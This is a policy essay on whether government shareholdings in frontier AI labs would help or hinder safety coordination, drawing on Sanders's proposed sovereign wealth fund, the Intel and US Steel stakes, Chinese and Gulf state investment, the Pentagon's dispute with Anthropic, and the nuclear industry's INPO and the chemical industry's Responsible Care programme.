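None of these proposals had taken effect by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the White House had released no details as of July, and no lab appears to have announced a deal since. Sanders's bill went to a Senate committee on June 18, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

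### What Sanders's bill would do to control of the labs

Sanders wants the shares mainly for their votes. Roll Call quotes him as saying that they would let Americans "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives". Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, a seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and place as many directors on each company's board as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission's directors could put public safety ahead of profit, regardless of the company's charter or state law.

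The bill would also remove most of the ownership differences between the labs. Each company would have to issue new shares until the government held half of every class. If the new shares carried the same rights as the old ones, Elon Musk's share of the votes in SpaceX's AI business would fall from about 82% to 41%, and Mark Zuckerberg's in Meta's from 60.8% to 30.4%. At OpenAI, the government would hold as much of the special Class N stock as the OpenAI Foundation does, so the Foundation could probably no longer choose directors alone. Anthropic's trust and founders would lose their separate powers in the same way.

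The bill would give companies with other businesses 90 days to separate their AI operations. Google would therefore have to give Google DeepMind the independence that DeepMind's founders once sought. The bill would also bar firms in other lines of business from holding an AI company, so it might force some of the labs' corporate investors to sell their stakes.

Although the commission would be a very powerful shareholder, it could not arrange a slowdown between labs, because the bill forbids it to use its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. The commission could press one lab to delay a dangerous model, but if it pressed three labs to observe the same delay, the companies or their customers could argue that it had broken the law. The sponsors evidently wanted to prevent a government-run cartel, but the bill makes no exception for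 safety.

### A shared owner and its information

OpenAI's version could still help rivals talk to each other, because the same government would have a modest stake in each one's success. An official who proposed a common testing rule could not fairly be accused of favoring OpenAI over Anthropic. That advantage depends on every major lab taking part. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and no share of any other lab, it could raise the value of its stake by delaying a new Claude model, and Anthropic would have good reason to doubt the decision.

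A neutral shareholder may still lack the power to coordinate the labs. The common owner in Gan's model reduces risk by setting the pace of all the labs, but a shareholder with a 5% stake and no board seat cannot set any lab's pace. Its stake also would not protect an agreement between the labs from antitrust law.

The government would also learn little about safety from a small stake, and officials already have a better source that doesn't require owning shares. In August 2026 the White House and the leading labs agreed on a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

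A board seat would give the government more information, but the government's director, like the Google executive on SpaceX's board, could not normally share it with a rival lab. Sanders's bill requires the commission to publish its votes and report on its directors' work, but exempts confidential company information from that report.

### The cost of regulating a company you own

Suppose a lab is worth $1.4 trillion, slightly less than Anthropic was in its November offering. If the state owns 5%, its stake is worth $70 billion. If a safety rule cuts the lab's value by 10%, shareholders lose $140 billion in total, including $7 billion for the state.

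That is a small sum for the federal government, about a thousandth of what it spends in a year. A larger stake would give the government more power over the lab, but it would also make the conflict more serious. Suppose the same rule would spare the public $30 billion in expected harm from accidents. A government that compared this benefit with the loss on its shares would adopt the rule if it owned 5% of the lab and stood to lose $7 billion, but not if it owned 50% and stood to lose $70 billion.

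The government already has a financial interest in the labs because it taxes their profits. If the lab in this example paid the full 21% federal rate on all its profits, its expected future taxes would be worth about $370 billion today. The same 10% fall would cost the Treasury about $37 billion, five times the loss on a 5% stake. This is an upper estimate, because companies usually pay less than the full rate. Even so, critics who treat the conflict of interest as entirely new exaggerate it.

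Shares differ from taxes in two ways that matter for regulation. First, a share price can fall the day officials announce a rule, whereas lost tax revenue is spread over many years and is hard to trace to the rule. Second, shares give the government an interest in particular companies. A government that owns part of OpenAI gains when OpenAI keeps out a new competitor, whereas one that only collects tax from every AI developer has little reason to care which of them succeeds.

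Payments to households would add political pressure. Sanders estimates that his fund would pay each American about $1,000 a year, but Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on dividends. His office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware. Paying out 5% of that, as the bill envisages, would take $350 billion a year. Since other investors would own the other half of the companies, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in total dividends. Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Voters waiting for their $1,000 might be unhappy with a commission that delayed a lucrative model.

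Critics on both sides of the argument over regulation see this danger. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government a reason to help AI companies grow, which suits Trump's preference for light regulation. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warned that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a public stake as insurance against regulation. News of OpenAI's idea came days after Washington delayed the release of GPT-5.6, which fits that suspicion. Altman had other possible motives, including winning government contracts and public goodwill, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which mattered most.

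### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants already awarded. It received no board seat and no special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The deal has gone very well financially, with Axios reporting in July 2026 that the shares had risen nearly 400%.

Trump's influence over Intel was clearest before the government owned any of the company. Two weeks before the deal, he demanded that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. After the two men met, Trump dropped the demand, Tan kept his job, and the government got its shares. The prospect of further attacks from the president probably did more to persuade Intel to negotiate than any shareholder right could.

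One term of the Intel deal gives the company a reason not to sell its factories. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which would shrink other shareholders' stakes. A safety agreement could include a similar term, requiring a lab that broke its promise to sell the government shares at a very low price. The penalty would be large and hard for the board to ignore. But the government would profit from finding a violation, so a neutral judge would need to decide whether the lab had broken its promise.

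The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividends but lets the president appoint a director and veto decisions such as moving the headquarters, sending production abroad or closing plants before certain dates. In September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary warned the company that Trump would use his veto, and US Steel reversed its decision.

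The government used a single share without cash-flow rights to change a business decision within weeks, while a stake worth billions gave it almost no formal say. For safety, the useful part of ownership is the veto. A golden share in a lab could let the government block the release of a model that had failed an agreed test, even if it received none of the lab's profits.

The precedent should also worry supporters of a slowdown, because the government used its golden share to stop the company from idling a plant. An administration that feared losing its lead over China could use a broadly worded veto to stop a lab from pausing. A golden share meant for safety would have to let the government delay a release without letting it prevent a lab from choosing to delay.

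### Chinese golden shares

The Chinese state often takes small stakes that come with control rights. In 2021 a company backed by China's internet regulator bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2023 a state fund took a 1% stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba. The Congressional Research Service reports that government venture capital in Chinese AI firms often comes with decision-making rights, and cites a finding that among firms with both government and private venture funding, 71% got the government's money first.

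These stakes mostly concern news, video and other online content, which the government censors. There is no public evidence that the state's directors have made either company test its AI models more carefully or share warnings with competitors. The government had also shown before the 2023 stake that it could discipline Alibaba without owning shares. It stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, in 2020 and fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for antitrust violations in 2021.

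The Chinese state has brought labs together on safety to some extent, but not through its shareholdings. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed common safety commitments through an industry alliance with government support. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalties, like most of the Western pledges. Because the alliance organized them rather than a common owner, companies with and without state shareholders could sign the same text.

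ByteDance also shows that a very small stake can create a lot of distrust. American politicians repeatedly cited the 1% holding in the debate that led to a 2024 law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. ByteDance replied that the stake was in a different subsidiary, but this persuaded few of them. Chinese officials could make the same argument about an American lab in which Washington owned 5%. They might see the lab's safety standards as an instrument of American policy, and doubt inspectors whose government would profit if Chinese labs slowed down. Amodei's plan for a global agreement depends on overcoming that kind of suspicion, and even a passive stake could make that harder.

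### Gulf and French public money

Abu Dhabi is the closest thing to a state that owns part of several American labs. Its investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. There is no sign that these shared investors have led the labs to cooperate more on safety, which suggests that common ownership by a government may not be enough to encourage cooperation. This is only a weak test of what a determined owner could do, because the stakes are small and the funds bought them for financial returns and closer ties with the AI industry.

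Gulf investors may have had more influence on where labs build data centers. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a very large data center in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI's investor MGX is based. But the emirate also offers cheap energy, land and political support, so OpenAI might have gone there without MGX's investment.

Anthropic's leaders worried about this kind of influence before accepting Gulf money. In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. He wanted the investors to have a financial stake but no control, but conceded that the hope of future investment could give them some soft power. The same hope could make a lab reluctant to join a slowdown.

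In France, the public investment bank Bpifrance has taken part in several funding rounds for Mistral, alongside much larger private investors. Public money has not made Mistral a leader on safety. It came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. In late 2023, the French government and Mistral both opposed binding EU rules for the most general AI models. The bank's holding was too small for a conflict between ownership and regulation to explain the government's position. France wanted a national competitor to the American labs, and would probably have defended Mistral without owning any of it.

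### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department's clash with Anthropic in early 2026 is the best case for comparing ownership with other forms of pressure. The department held no shares in Anthropic but was a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose.

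On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of that week to agree. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company, or to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures in late March. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

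As a customer and regulator, the government could threaten Anthropic's sales to every military contractor. A 5% shareholder could only have voted against a few directors or sold its shares, and Anthropic's structure would have let the company ignore it. The government's pressure still did not change Anthropic's two limits.

The Pentagon found another supplier even though hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits and that its contract reflected them. OpenAI later added clearer language on surveillance.

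The order of events matters more for coordination than the motives. The three labs had different terms, so the department could bargain with each separately and punish the one that held out. If the labs had agreed on both limits beforehand, the department would have had far less to gain from threatening any of them, although a joint refusal to sell would raise antitrust problems. Ownership explains little about which labs resisted, since the two mission-controlled labs responded differently.

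The government has also used its power over releases, most directly when the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Companies can also push back when the government owns no shares in them. R&D World reported that in May, Trump canceled the signing of an order on AI hours before the ceremony, after Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks called him to argue that its 90-day review of models would slow American labs. He later signed a very similar order. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks also opposes government equity, which he regards as a step toward nationalization.

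If the US government had owned 5% of Anthropic in February, its stake would have been worth about $19 billion at the $380 billion valuation of that month's funding round. A designation that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost taxpayers $1.9 billion. That might have made officials a little more reluctant to punish a lab, whether for keeping a safety limit or for breaking one.

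## Evidence from other industries with mixed ownership

Agreements between frontier labs are at most three years old, too recent to show whether cooperation lasts among companies with different owners. Nuclear operators have cooperated on safety for more than 45 years and chemical companies for more than 35, and researchers have measured some of the results. Companies controlled by foundations provide evidence of how a business behaves when its owner has a public purpose.

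### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. Every organization licensed to run a commercial reactor has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

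Investors owned most of these operators, but the federal government owned the Tennessee Valley Authority, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District was a local public body, and Dairyland in Wisconsin was a cooperative. INPO sets its dues by the number of plants and reactors a member runs. Its bylaws reserve a board seat for a "public utility", presumably a publicly owned one.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies reviews each plant. *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (World Nuclear News) reports that some 13,000 outside experts had taken part. The team applies standards that often go beyond legal requirements, and INPO scores the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The company's chief executive hears the criticism in person, but the public never sees the report. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho (2026, *A critical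 moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that these reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh is not a neutral witness, since he was on loan to INPO when Trump nominated him to the commission (ANS, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

Members must also report problems to INPO, within six working days for the most urgent events. INPO analyzes the reports and sends warnings to every operator. Operators must follow the recommendations in the two most serious classes of warning, and inspectors later check whether each plant has done so, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The Frontier Model Forum's members, by contrast, decide for themselves what to share.

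If a company ignores its inspectors, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it gained more authority after a review by senior executives. INPO can also suspend a member, but as of 2007 it had never needed to, partly because a suspended company would struggle to get insurance. The operators' collective insurer can read INPO's confidential reports, and a plant's rating affects its premium.

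The operators are liable for each other's accidents too. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. The commentator Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry founded INPO so quickly. A city and an investor-owned company owe the same amount per reactor, so both have a financial reason to worry about other owners' badly run plants.

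The NRC can also shut a plant down. INPO normally keeps its findings from the NRC, although it encourages members to show them to NRC staff at the plant. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry that uses INPO as a comparison, reports that INPO has twice given the NRC an assessment itself. In one of those cases, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

### How much credit INPO deserves

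US nuclear plants became much safer and more productive after 1979. INPO's figures show that in the early 1980s a typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most reactors went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

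It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. All the operators joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* notes that this problem is common in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Critics argue that self-regulation weakened the NRC's oversight. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

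Membership did not prevent serious failures under any type of owner. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority shut all five of its reactors in 1985 because of safety problems. Two years later the NRC closed the investor-owned Peach Bottom plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. In 2002 workers at the investor-owned Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

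A better test of ownership came when US states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, which had to sell at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with those that had not changed hands, before and after the sales, on measures such as fires, sudden power changes and workers' radiation exposure. If anything, safety improved at the sold reactors, despite widespread fears that the new owners would spend less on it, and even though the reactors generated more electricity.

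Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor was very profitable in these markets, so its owner lost a lot of money if a safety problem closed it. This incentive depends on a regulator that can close the reactor, and it weakens at a plant that is about to retire. The safety measures are also weak evidence about the risk of a very rare disaster. The sales mostly moved reactors from one kind of private owner to another while changing how the owners earned money, so the results cannot show whether public owners are safer than private ones. They do suggest that an owner's losses from an accident can matter more than its desire for profit.

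### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar shock in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association made a program called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The association had about 180 members a decade later.

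Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices but few measurable targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, but King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for poor results. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

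King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked, using government records of 246 toxic chemicals released by 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much pollution was normal for a plant of a given size and industry in each year. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

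Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, so they were cautious about concluding that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

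Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join the program, as were those that polluted more than others in their sector. Joining was therefore a poor sign of good conduct, much as it has been among AI developers. King and Lenox did not compare types of owner, so their results do not show whether mixed ownership contributed to the program's weakness.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized the study because too few companies joined or left during the period to give precise estimates, and because its data on output were unreliable. They also tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that join and those that don't, for instance by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict membership. They still found that members' plants polluted no less than comparable plants owned by non-members, and by some estimates more.

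The results for accidents are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Using a different statistical method, they estimated only 0.66 per 100 plants. The results may differ from those for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, AI labs should find it easier to cooperate on preventing failures that hurt their own business than on reducing risks that fall mainly on the public.

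Responsible Care may also have helped its members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the program began. This benefited the industry whether or not its plants became safer. A safety pledge by AI labs that reassured the public in the same way could reduce the pressure on them to do more.

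### Outside certification

King and Lenox thought self-regulation might need well-informed outsiders who could impose penalties. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have an outside body certify them, which let researchers test part of that idea.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members and non-members of the program among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no clear effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare, but they give little support to the expectation that inspection alone would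 fix the program.

A likely reason is that certifiers could check a company's procedures but not fine it or close a plant. A company can have excellent paperwork and still pollute as much as before. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits and that members' greenhouse gas emissions, relative to output, have fallen by 14% since 2017, but it gives no figure for non-members.

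The auditors and embedded evaluators that AI companies have promised to accept could not stop a training run either. Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that the labs should agree in advance on what happens after a bad report.

### Companies controlled by foundations

Nuclear operators and chemical companies rarely had owners like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust. The nearest equivalents are mostly in northern Europe. Denmark has about 1,000 companies controlled by foundations, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Both companies' foundations own a minority of the shares but hold most of the votes. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares, and a separate trust holds nearly all the votes.

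Such owners do seem to be patient. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that Danish foundations kept their stakes for longer than other owners. Their companies changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that these companies also had better reputations, paid their employees more and retained them longer. Selection may explain part of these differences, because founders are more likely to create a foundation for a business that is already successful.

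Patience could help a lab keep an agreement that costs money now and brings benefits later. But none of these studies measures whether foundation-owned companies cooperate more readily with their rivals, and individual cases give little reason to assume they do. Bosch cooperated with competitors, but to fix the prices of car parts, for which it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015. In 2023 the British drug industry's trade association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years for breaking its code of practice on promoting medicines.

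A foundation can also push a company it controls to move faster. By October 2025, Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. Its chair and six other directors agreed to leave that month because the controlling foundation wanted faster and more extensive change to make the company more competitive.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed better financially when there was more distance between the foundation and the company's managers. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance leads the foundation's board to judge the company much as an outside investor would. At an AI lab like OpenAI, where mostly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, separate boards could make supervision more independent but also more focused on profit.

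### What held different owners together

INPO gave operators reasons to cooperate that did not depend on what their owners wanted. A shutdown costs the owner money and a bad score embarrasses the chief executive, whether the plant belongs to a city or a private company. In the two-lab game, a large enough penalty also gave labs a reason to cooperate whatever their owners wanted. Companies in Responsible Care made similar promises but had much weaker reasons to keep them.

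Safety was also good for business. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At that rate, the six automatic shutdowns a year that were typical in the early 1980s would have cost a plant $60 million. INPO never had to persuade its members to produce less, and they eventually produced much more. INPO therefore avoided the bargaining over prices and quotas that makes cartels among dissimilar firms fragile.

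| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | Members themselves; outside certifiers since 2005 | Auditors and evaluators, if labs keep their recent promises |
| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums, pressure from other executives, possible shutdown | Mostly embarrassment | Mostly embarrassment; occasional government orders |
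| Liability for a rival's accident | Yes, by law | No | No |
| Effect of safety on income | Usually raises it | Varies | Varies; a slowdown reduces it |

### Would the nuclear model work for AI labs?

For INPO's first 20 years, most operators had regulated prices and their own local customers, so they lost nothing by teaching another company to run its reactors better. About half the reactors later faced competition, but the operators still shared safety information while keeping cost and sales data private. This competition was mild, because a reactor can normally sell all its power at the market price however well other reactors run. AI labs compete for the same subscribers, and a lab with a better model can take them from another within weeks.

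Nuclear operators also used similar technology. Nearly all American reactors use one of two related designs, so a faulty valve at one plant was a useful warning to many others. Frontier models are similar enough that some warnings from one lab would apply to others, such as a warning about a new way to get around safeguards. However, labs treat their training methods as valuable secrets, and inspections by rival labs would expose those secrets in a way that inspections between power companies do not.

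Dozens of new nuclear companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build reactors to their own designs. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some developers that want to protect their intellectual property. These startups resemble AI labs more than the old utilities do, so their hesitation suggests that INPO's model may not transfer easily to AI. The hesitation may be temporary, since most of the startups have no plant to inspect yet. Oklo, a reactor company that Sam Altman has backed, hopes to join the supplier program.

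The NRC's power to close a plant is harder to replace. The US government has suspended a model once, but an American lab does not need a license to train one, and no agency has permanent inspectors inside the labs. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe that outsiders can warn most labs but not stop them. They reviewed fifty older safeguards, from football referees to trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They therefore want each lab to start by publishing who has the power to stop its systems. This is sensible, although a list of well-known safeguards probably leaves out many single rules that nobody copied. INPO, by contrast, began with the whole industry joining at once.

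Congress could copy the nuclear industry's shared liability more easily than its inspections. If every frontier lab had to pay part of the damages when any one of them caused a disaster, Meta would have a financial reason to care about safety at SpaceX, whatever Zuckerberg or Musk wanted. The labs would then have good reason to create their own inspectors, as the nuclear operators did. The payments would have to be large enough to matter to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, but small enough not to drive out smaller developers. Insurers would also find it hard to set premiums for disasters that have never happened.

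INPO spent about five years overcoming resistance from some members, and Responsible Care took 16 years to require outside certification. If Amodei's warning about AI agents is right, the labs have far less time.
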